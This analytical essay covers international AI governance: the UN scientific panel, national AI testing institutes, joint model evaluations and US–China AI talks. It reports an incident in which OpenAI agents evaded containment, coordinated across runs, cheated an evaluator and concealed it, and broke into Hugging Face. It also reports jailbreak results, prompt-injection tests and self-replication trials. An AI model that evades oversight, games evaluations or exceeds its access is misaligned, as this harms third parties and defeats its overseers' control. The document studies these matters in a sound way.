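The panel says very little about national models that answer differently. In one bullet point, it reports that state media control "might shape" models' answers, citing the 37-country study by Waight and colleagues. In another, it says that models appear to reflect the ideology of their creators and that states have growing incentives to influence them. It does not discuss what happens when governments rely on different models.

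Elsewhere, the panel presents national AI mainly as a way to reduce dependence. It says that domestic computing power gives a country autonomy and that nobody can revoke access to an open-weight model. It lists Russia's GigaChat and YandexGPT among the contributions to open-weight AI but does not mention refusals like those in Meduza's test.

The panel gives more attention to the opposite danger, that everyone will rely on the same few systems. Only a handful of firms can afford to train the most powerful models, and it warns that this could make knowledge and culture more uniform, with dominant languages crowding out the rest. People speak more than 7,000 languages, and current models work well in only a small fraction of them. In Tigrinya, which 7 to 9 million people speak in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, machine translation has turned "smallpox" into "syphilis" and "intravenous antibiotics"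 into "intravenous insecticides".

If governments all relied on the same few models, they would often get the same answers, but those answers could contain the same mistakes, and most governments would have had no part in the judgements behind them. Building local models reduces that problem but can create the problem that Pan and Xu measured in China. The panel does not weigh one danger against the other. It also admits that researchers poorly understand how individual conversations with AI erode shared facts, so its chapter on shared reality is more tentative than it sounds.

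### The break-in at Hugging Face

An incident in 2026 tested whether the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI could establish facts quickly. Between May and July, OpenAI was training and evaluating AI agents on cybersecurity tasks. According to the panel's *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, the agents got around network restrictions, exchanged messages between runs that OpenAI meant to keep separate, and cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it. They also broke into parts of OpenAI's and Hugging Face's systems. No human directed the individual steps.

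The attack on Hugging Face lasted from July 11 to 13, and OpenAI failed to detect it for days, according to the OECD's *OpenAI AI Agent Escapes Containment, Hacks Hugging Face in Multi-Day Breach* (2026). Hugging Face reported the intrusion on July 16. OpenAI confirmed on July 21 that its agents were responsible, according to 80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI*. On July 19, between the two announcements, five agents ran commands on OpenAI's own research computers, changed evaluation settings and retrieved private grading code, according to an OpenAI account that Zvi Mowshowitz (November 2026) quotes in *AI #195*.

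The public description of the incident changed over the following weeks. METR (August 2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration …*, and the OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Orchestrate Unauthorized Takeover of German Wiki* (2026) followed in September:

| Source | Published | Agents involved | What they did |
|---|---|---|---|
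| OECD | July 25 | One | Attacked Hugging Face over several days |
| METR | August | About 1,200 | Communicated on an unauthorised message board; about 700 joined the attack |
| OECD | September 6 | Thousands | Posted more than 18,000 messages on a German programming site; attacked Hugging Face |

The counts may refer to different episodes. METR's counts deserve more weight, because an AI system generates the OECD's summaries and the OECD warns that they do not represent its official views. Still, a diplomat quoting the July summary would have described one rogue system, while a colleague quoting the September summary would have described a swarm.

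The panel published its brief on September 21, two months after OpenAI's admission, in an "advance unedited" version. Its members worked from the two companies' disclosures, METR's investigation and wider research, and had no power to demand more. It helped that the attack had a victim, Hugging Face, which noticed the intrusion itself and reported it five days before OpenAI accepted responsibility. If the agents had broken only into OpenAI's computers, outsiders would have depended on OpenAI to tell them about it.

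The members also explain how training could produce such behaviour. An agent may learn to get a high score in a way its trainers did not intend (reward hacking) or to interfere with the scoring itself (reward tampering). METR's findings fit this explanation, since the agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how OpenAI scored the evaluation rather than to steal answer keys.

In its press release, the panel gave two interpretations. The "default" was that someone had overlooked basic cybersecurity practices. The more serious one was that current training methods can lead agents to adopt their own goals, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they do. The panel did not estimate how likely a severe loss of control is, or when one might happen. It warned only that stopping these agents does not show that people could control more capable ones. It made no recommendations, but described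 how aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity manage comparable risks, for example through incident reporting. It argued that no single company or country sees enough incidents to spot every pattern, which is a good reason for governments to pool their reports.

### What the critics say

Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, object to the panel's choice of case, its framing, its proposed solution and its opaque way of working. They do not deny that the agents went online and broke into another organisation's systems. They think the main failure was OpenAI's oversight, and that the panel presented corporate misconduct as a technical mystery and neglected an established remedy, corporate liability. The panel and these critics therefore agree on much of what happened but disagree about who or what was at fault.

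The criticism is only partly fair, because the panel did mention overlooked security practices, though it emphasized training methods more. California later sued OpenAI, on November 16, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times's *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (November 2026).

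Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, had made a similar complaint about the July report. The panel defines AI systems as machines that "perceive, learn and act", and Salvaggio argues that this leaves out the people who build and train them. He points out that the panel itself attributes harm mainly to design and deployment decisions. The omission also matters for national models, because people who rely on a definition that leaves out developers are less likely to ask which government influenced those developers.

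Other critics question the panel's independence. Ahmed (2026) reported in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties* that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed the AI companies it assessed. Oweke notes that four of the 40 members work mainly for large American technology firms, and doubts that the panel can stay free of their influence. The July report lists each member's country but not their employer.

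Candidates and members must disclose their conflicts of interest, but the resolution does not require the UN to publish the disclosures and has no rule for what should happen when the UN finds a conflict. It requires donations to be public, and the panel lists Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund as its donors. The members have promised not to take instructions from any government or other source, and the UN does not review their findings.

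Four of the panel's 40 members can't dictate a text that needs broad consensus, and a panel captured by the industry would be unlikely to criticize companies' control over safety evidence, as this one did. Influence over which subjects the panel chooses, or how it frames them, would be harder to detect. Published rules on drafting and conflicts of interest, which Britain asked for, would make such influence easier to check.

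A final concern is that 40 people from different countries will reach agreement by leaving out whatever might offend a government. The panel's examples of election interference partly support this. The members describe fake phone calls in the voice of "a sitting Head of State" without naming President Biden or the United States, which a reader can learn only from the references. When they mention Romania's annulled presidential election, they name the country only in a footnote. On the other hand, they state plainly that American and Chinese companies develop almost all leading models, and they name Anthropic and its Mythos model when discussing cyberattacks. The text seems vaguest on findings that involve a particular country's politics, which is also where national AI systems differ most.

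### Geneva and after

The panel presented its report at the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in Geneva on July 6 and 7. The co-chairs called it a common baseline for governments everywhere, according to Mila, the Quebec research institute that Bengio founded. A centre at Fudan University in Shanghai also emphasised consensus in *First Report of the UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI Released* (2026). The report addressed what developing countries and China had asked for, with a chapter on countries' capacity to influence how AI develops.

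The format gave governments little reason to take a position on the report's findings. They had five days to read the report before the meeting. The resolution provides for a presentation, speeches and thematic discussions, after which the Dialogue's two co-chairs, in this case El Salvador and Estonia, write a summary. No government has to accept any of the findings. Each government knew that the others had received the report, but not whether they believed it.

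The September brief reached a more powerful audience. The panel released it as world leaders gathered in New York, and two days later Bengio attended a Security Council meeting on AI and international security. The panel's members had suggested that AI safety may be becoming a matter of collective security, a suggestion near the limit of their mandate, which excludes military AI. Governments were already responding to the incident in other ways. The EU was investigating before the brief came out, and the incident has prompted questions in the US Congress and a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders to ban superintelligence.

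The panel's next annual report is due before the second Dialogue, in New York in May 2027. The co-chairs of that meeting will also hold talks among governments to reach "common understandings" on priorities for governing AI. Those talks could give governments their first chance to accept some of the panel's findings in front of one another. The results will inform a review of the Global Digital Compact at the General Assembly session that opens in September 2027, when governments may also decide whether the panel continues.

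## National testing institutes and their joint tests

The UN panel and the International AI Safety Report summarise tests that other people ran. Companies run most of those tests on their own models, but since 2023 several governments have set up institutes with the engineers and computers to run tests themselves. An institute with access to a model can find out what it does without relying on the developer's summary. But each institute answers to one government, and some of its findings concern a rival country's products.

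The American institute, part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), opened as the US AI Safety Institute. In June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, re-established it as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and it published most of its work on Chinese models under that name. It has since become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and NIST now writes "SI" where it used to write "AI". According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, its mandate includes helping companies test their systems, assessing "adversary" systems and looking for "malign foreign influence" in them, and working to ensure that the United States dominates international standards.

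### DeepSeek and the "four times" claim

On September 30, 2025, CAISI published a comparison of three models from China's DeepSeek with three from OpenAI and one from Anthropic. The 19 benchmarks included public ones and private ones that CAISI had built with universities and other federal agencies. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, the best American model solved over 20 percent more software and hacking tasks than the best DeepSeek model. When the testers used a common jailbreak, a trick for getting around a model's safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94 percent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models.

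CAISI also reported that DeepSeek's models echoed four times as many "inaccurate and misleading" Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did. The direction of this difference is consistent with what Pan and Xu and other academics have found. But a minister can't tell from the ratio alone how often the models echo such narratives. The ratio would be four if American models did so in 1% of answers and DeepSeek's in 4%, or if the rates were 20% and 80%.

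Lutnick presented the results as proof that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted". For every other government, that warning also applies to American models. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* quotes a Republican congressman, Darin LaHood, who hoped the findings would win support for a bill to ban DeepSeek on government devices, and an analyst who called Chinese models "Huawei on steroids". These political uses don't make the measurements wrong, but they make them easy for Beijing to dismiss, because an assessment can be credible and still lack legitimacy with the people it concerns.

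### The "CCP alignment score"

In December 2025 CAISI used a fuller measure, the "CCP alignment score," in its evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI. CAISI defined the score as the percentage of Communist Party talking points that a model's answer agrees with, averaged over all the test questions. For example, if the testers list four talking points for a question about Taiwan and the model's answer agrees with one of them, the model scores 25 percent on that question.

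Kimi K2 Thinking scored about 26 percent in Chinese, 7 percent in English, and lower still in Spanish and Arabic. Its score in Chinese was roughly the same as that of DeepSeek's R1-0528, which CAISI called the most censored Chinese model it had tested. A diplomat questioning the model in English would therefore see much less of the official line than a colleague using Chinese.

CAISI, an American agency, decides what counts as a talking point, and a talking point need not be false. For example, the Chinese government often mentions how many people have escaped poverty, and much of what it says about this is accurate. In September CAISI counted only narratives it considered inaccurate or misleading, but its December definition dropped that condition. The score also depends on how the testers treat refusals, because a model that declines to discuss Tiananmen is censored but repeats no talking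 point.

No one can yet use the score to track Chinese models over time, either. CAISI added questions and talking points for the Kimi test, so the results can't be compared with those in its DeepSeek report. It also gave no such score for the Chinese models it assessed in the spring and summer of 2026. Waight's team found in its academic audit that DeepSeek V4 Pro was by then strongly favourable to China's leaders in English as well as Chinese.

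### Two months behind, or eight

The 2026 evaluations focus on what Chinese models can do. CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and concluded that it was about eight months behind the best American models. DeepSeek reported results level with those of models released about two months earlier.

CAISI combines many benchmarks into one figure with a method from school examinations. It treats each model as a student with an ability θ and each task as an exam question with a difficulty δ. The chance that model *i* solves task *j* is

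*p*ᵢⱼ = 1 / (1 + e^–(θᵢ – δⱼ))

so a model whose ability equals a task's difficulty solves it half the time. CAISI finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results, then puts the abilities on a scale where 400 extra points multiply the odds of success by ten. DeepSeek V4 Pro got 800 points, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 got 999 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 got 1,260. On a task that DeepSeek's model solves half the time, the scale predicts that Opus 4.6 would succeed about 76 percent of the time and GPT-5.5 about 93 percent.

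The eight months depend heavily on which tests go into the calculation, as a selection of the scores shows:

| Test | Subject | Questions | Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SMT 2025 | School mathematics | Public | 94% | 96% |
| GPQA-Diamond | Graduate science | Public | 91% | 90% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Fixing software | Public | 79% | 74% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Hacking puzzles | Public | 46% | 32% |
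| ARC-AGI-2 | Abstract reasoning | Semi-private | 63% | 46% |
| PortBench | Translating programs | Private | 60% | 44% |

Both models score close to full marks on mathematics and science, so those tests can hardly separate them. DeepSeek's model falls behind on the last three, none of which appeared in the company's own report. Its developers may have chosen tests that suited it, or its training data may have included some of the public questions. CAISI says it chose its own tests before it saw any results, which is a good answer to the suspicion that it also picked tests selectively. But it gives every subject equal weight, however many tests the subject has, and someone who cared mostly about science would see a smaller gap.

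CAISI repeated DeepSeek's GPQA-Diamond test and got a matching result, so both sides accept at least one figure for the model. Nobody in China can repeat CAISI's own test, PortBench, because CAISI keeps it private. CAISI has good reason to do so, since a published test soon ends up in training data, but it means Chinese experts can see the PortBench scores without the test that produced them.

In July the institute assessed GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from another Beijing company, Z.ai. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) prints the company's claims beside its own findings. Z.ai placed the model between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 for coding. CAISI agreed that GLM-5.2 was probably the strongest open-weight model for coding at its release, but measured it at 42 percent on PortBench, well below the older Opus 4.6. Overall, GLM-5.2 matched a six-month-old OpenAI model.

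Some of CAISI's findings favour Chinese models. Its 2025 report found an American model cheaper than DeepSeek's best, but in 2026 DeepSeek V4 Pro cost less than the nearest American equivalent on five of seven benchmarks. None of 31 public attacks hijacked GLM-5.2 when it worked as an agent. For the mathematics tests, the testers used a prompt supplied by Z.ai because scores were 5 to 10 percent lower without it, which suggests that CAISI was not simply trying to embarrass Chinese companies. The worst findings concerned safeguards. GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious hacking requests, but it refused none of ten tasks that asked it to build a working attack step by step, and it answered sensitive biological questions more often than the American models.

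NIST has since added an entry on GLM-5.3, which Z.ai released on August 14. It is also taking comments until February 2027 on draft guidance for measuring "uplift", or how much a model adds to what people could do without it.

### What Chinese institutions test

China has no single counterpart to CAISI. The China AI Safety and Development Association, which presented itself to foreign institutes in early 2025, is a coalition of existing universities, laboratories and state-linked research bodies, and its members do the testing.

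In July 2025, the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory published one of the broadest Chinese evaluations, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*. It tests Chinese and American models against two thresholds for each danger, a yellow line that serves as an early warning and a red line that no model should cross. The researchers found that no model had crossed a red line or reached the yellow line for hacking. Most had reached the yellow line for persuading and manipulating people, and the researchers could not rule out that most had also reached it for biological and chemical risks.

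This finding is compatible with CAISI's report two months later, which found large differences in hacking ability between American and Chinese models. The laboratory tested whether any model was dangerous enough to cross a threshold, while CAISI tested which model was best. One model can be far ahead of another while both stay below the threshold. The two institutions didn't test exactly the same models and published their results in different units, so the results can't be compared directly.

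In December 2024, researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai reported a direct comparison of two AI systems, testing whether each could make a running copy of itself without human help. The system built on Meta's Llama 3.1 succeeded in half of the trials, and the one built on Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 succeeded in 90 percent. Both models are open-weight, so American researchers could repeat the experiment.

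CAISI downloaded the parameters of DeepSeek's and Z.ai's models and ran them on its own servers, without asking either company. This is often impossible with the strongest American models. CAISI has voluntary agreements with American developers, and for its tests of ability it used versions of their models with some safeguards switched off. Chinese institutes have no such arrangement, and OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their services in China. The American government can therefore check facts about leading Chinese models far more easily than the Chinese government can check facts about American ones.

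China and the United States test models' political answers against opposite standards. China's regulator audits models to make sure they keep to the official position, while CAISI counts agreement with that position as a fault. A model that describes Taiwan as a province of China would probably pass the Chinese audit and lose marks in CAISI's evaluation. More exchange between the testers would not make these results agree.

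### Ten members without China

Governments that trust one another more have tried to share testing. In November 2024, the institutes of ten members met in San Francisco to form the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. The members, which do not include China, are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States.

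The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) said it wanted to start a new phase of cooperation on AI safety. In 2025 it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The American institute had already dropped "safety" from its name, and the British one had replaced it with "security". The network's new name emphasizes measurement, which suits a group whose members disagree about how worried to be about AI.

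The network of national testing institutes is still political. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) lists the American institute's aims in the Network as promoting innovation, reflecting American values and countering "authoritarian influence". A Chinese institute could hardly join on those terms, even if the other nine members wanted it to.

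### One model in three laboratories

The Network's first joint test came closest to asking whether different institutes find the same facts. In October and November 2024 the American, British and Singaporean institutes all tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. In climate science, many models go through the same experiments, and here one model went through the same experiments in several laboratories. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* gives these scores for school mathematics problems and for a reading test that includes some unanswerable questions:

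| Institute | Mathematics, first result | Mathematics, corrected | Reading test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 89.9 | 96.2 | 77.5 |
| United Kingdom | 94.8 | 94.8 | 73.3 |
| United States | 96.4 | 96.4 | 82.7 |

The mathematics scores differed by up to 6.5 points, although all three institutes had given the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step. They exchanged code and the model's answers, and traced the difference to limits on answer length and to how their software extracted the final number from the text. After Singapore corrected its set-up, the largest gap was 1.6 points.

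The reading scores still differed because the institutes had prompted the model differently. The Americans asked for step-by-step reasoning and refined detailed instructions, while the others used basic ones. Both approaches are reasonable, since the first shows what the model can do when carefully prompted and the second is closer to what an ordinary user would get. Different instructions alone may therefore account for much of a gap of more than nine points, so comparing a model tested in London with another tested in Beijing would mean little unless the testers had first agreed on the instructions.

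### Ten languages and several legal systems

The other nine members carried out the next two exercises without the United States. In February 2025, led by Singapore, they tested Mistral Large, from France, and Google's Gemma 2. They used prompts in ten languages, including more than 6,000 newly translated prompts. The prompts were meant to draw out harmful answers about matters such as crime, privacy and copyright. An AI model judged the answers, and people who knew the languages then checked its judgments.

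*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that human reviewers found 85 percent of one model's answers acceptable and 74 percent of another's. The paper does not identify which model received which score. Safeguards were usually a little weaker outside English. An AI judge disagreed with the human reviewers on 19 percent of the Japanese answers, 15 percent of the Telugu and 11 percent of the Mandarin. It often missed answers that opened with a warning and then gave the harmful information. In one case, a user asked about running a DNA test on a lock of a named man's hair, and the model mentioned the legal issues and explained what the test would need. The AI judge accepted this answer, but the human reviewer rejected it.

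Some disagreements came from differences in national law, not from the model. Canadian testers checked the Cantonese answers, including answers to a prompt about copying T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*. Copyright in Eliot's work ended in Canada in 2016, so copying the poem was legal there and the model had no violation to refuse. The right answer depended on the tester's country, as it might for a question about who owns a disputed islet.

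### Testing agents

In the third exercise, the same nine members tested agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks with tools such as email or a web browser. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the exercise's two parts. Singapore led the part on fraud and leaks of private information, which was run in nine languages. In a typical task, an agent had to read a file containing a hidden instruction to send the user's data to a stranger.

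The agents behaved safely far less often than the chatbots in the previous exercise. Depending on the language, one agent passed 33 to 57 percent of the tasks and the other 14 to 35 percent. The two exercises used different models and tasks, so the drop is only a rough sign that agents are harder to make safe. Two AI judges also did worse than before: one disagreed with the human annotators on 15 to 36 percent of the tasks and the other on 23 to 41 percent. The annotators did not always agree with each other either, for example on whether an agent should send a patient's data to a doctor without removing the name.

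Britain led the other part, which tested hacking. Its institute, the EU's AI Office and Australia ran two open-weight models through two sets of hacking puzzles. Each ran a common baseline, then changed different settings to see which affected the results. The choice of puzzles made the most difference, while extra computing for each attempt and the wording of the instructions made little. They also found faults in the tests. Signs of a technical problem, such as a missing file or a failed connection, appeared in 40 percent of one model's failures and 13 percent of the other's. One puzzle told the agent to open "encrypt.txt" when the real file was "encrypt.py", which caused four of ten attempts to fail. A government that saw only the final score would have underestimated the models.

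The exercise also shows how easily a finding can change from one document to another. Seah and colleagues found that model E's success rate fell when the testers made its output more random, while model F was hardly affected. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*, the British institute's summary of the same work, reports that F's rate fell and E was hardly affected. Outsiders cannot rerun the test to check which is right, because the members have not identified the models.

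The members wanted to compare testing methods, not rank models, so they did not disclose which model received which score in the second exercise and withheld the models' names in the third. Ten governments have learned a good deal together about how to test AI, but these two exercises gave them almost no facts about particular products that they could cite to one another.

### What the testers agree on

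The members agreed on a list of practices after meeting in San Diego in December 2025. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* lists eight points, several of which address problems that arose in the joint tests. Evaluators should decide what a test is for before they design it, and choose whether to measure a model's best performance or its ordinary performance. They should report their methods in enough detail for others to repeat the work, state the uncertainty, check transcripts for faults, and consider different languages and cultures. They should also describe each evaluation separately and make the main findings clear to non-specialists.

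The members left five questions open:

- whether every test should start from a theory of how the ability it measures could cause harm;
- what to put first when money, staff and time are short;
- which details to publish and which to keep back, since a good test of hacking ability may help a hacker;
- how flexible a standard report form should be;
- how to test a whole AI system, with its tools and filters, and not only the model inside it.

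In Haas's terms, the members have begun to agree on tests of validity, the feature of an expert community that national AI systems seemed most likely to disturb. According to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), they completed their first guidance document for independent evaluators in Seoul in July 2026. Three institutes also published their own answers to the open questions. Singapore wrote about testing whole systems. Canada argued for as much openness as possible, except for details such as data on biological weapons or hacking. France advised evaluators to begin with the decision a test is meant to inform and ask what result would change it.

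### A joint verdict on Kimi K3

The British and American institutes went further that month and jointly published a finding about a named model. Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026, and planned to let anyone download it by July 27. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) appeared on July 23, so other governments could read it while the model could still be recalled.

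The institutes first asked Kimi K3 to turn 41 known flaws in the software behind Google's Chrome browser into working attacks. It scored 32 percent, ahead of GLM-5.2 at 24 percent, but it never reached the most serious stage, in which the attacker can run any program on the victim's machine. The best American models reached that stage on about 20 of the 41 flaws.

The testers then had Kimi K3 attack a simulated company network that a human expert would need about 20 hours to take over. On average, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of the 32-step attack, GLM-5.2 reached step 11, and the best American models reached between steps 28 and 29. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one attempt out of ten, so it can sometimes break into a small, badly defended network unaided. The simulated network was easier than a real target because it had no defenders and contained a deliberate way in. Kimi K3's safeguards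 did not stop it from attempting the attack.

The testers called the assessment preliminary. Because of the way Moonshot hosted the model, they could run only some of their tests, and their overall estimate of its hacking ability rests on the Chrome flaws alone. GLM-5.2's score also differs slightly from the 21 percent, with a margin of about one point, that CAISI had given it on the same Chrome benchmark two weeks earlier, and neither publication explains the difference. The two institutes present the results as shared and don't say which of them ran which tests, so readers get one finding that both governments' experts accept, without the check that two separate sets of results would have provided.

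### Washington and Beijing

The United States and China, whose companies build the strongest models, have no joint tests. But after a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a regular dialogue with China on AI and a channel for AI incidents, as Axios (September 2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*.

Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. According to Catherine Thorbecke (December 2026), in *The AI arms race has a new front*, Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details, while the Chinese account said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America (November 2026) reported in *US,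 China leaders agree on human control of military SI...* that no written statement released after the talks contained that agreement.

The two versions are different commitments. An officer who spends a few seconds approving each target on a list drawn up by an AI system is involved in the decision, but it is doubtful that the officer controls the system. With no agreed text, each government can keep its own version, and neither can be sure which one the other thinks it accepted. In November 2024, Xi and President Biden made a narrower agreement that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included it in their written accounts, which gave each a public statement to hold the other to.

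An incident channel is a more modest tool that could be useful even between governments that agree on little. Suppose a Chinese company's AI agents escaped from a test and broke into an American hospital's computers. Beijing could use the channel to tell Washington that no official had ordered the attack. If the model was open-weight, American experts could test part of that account by running the model themselves to see whether it behaves that way without instructions. If an American company's closed model had broken into a hospital in Shanghai, Chinese experts could not run it, and Beijing would have to decide whether to believe Washington's message.
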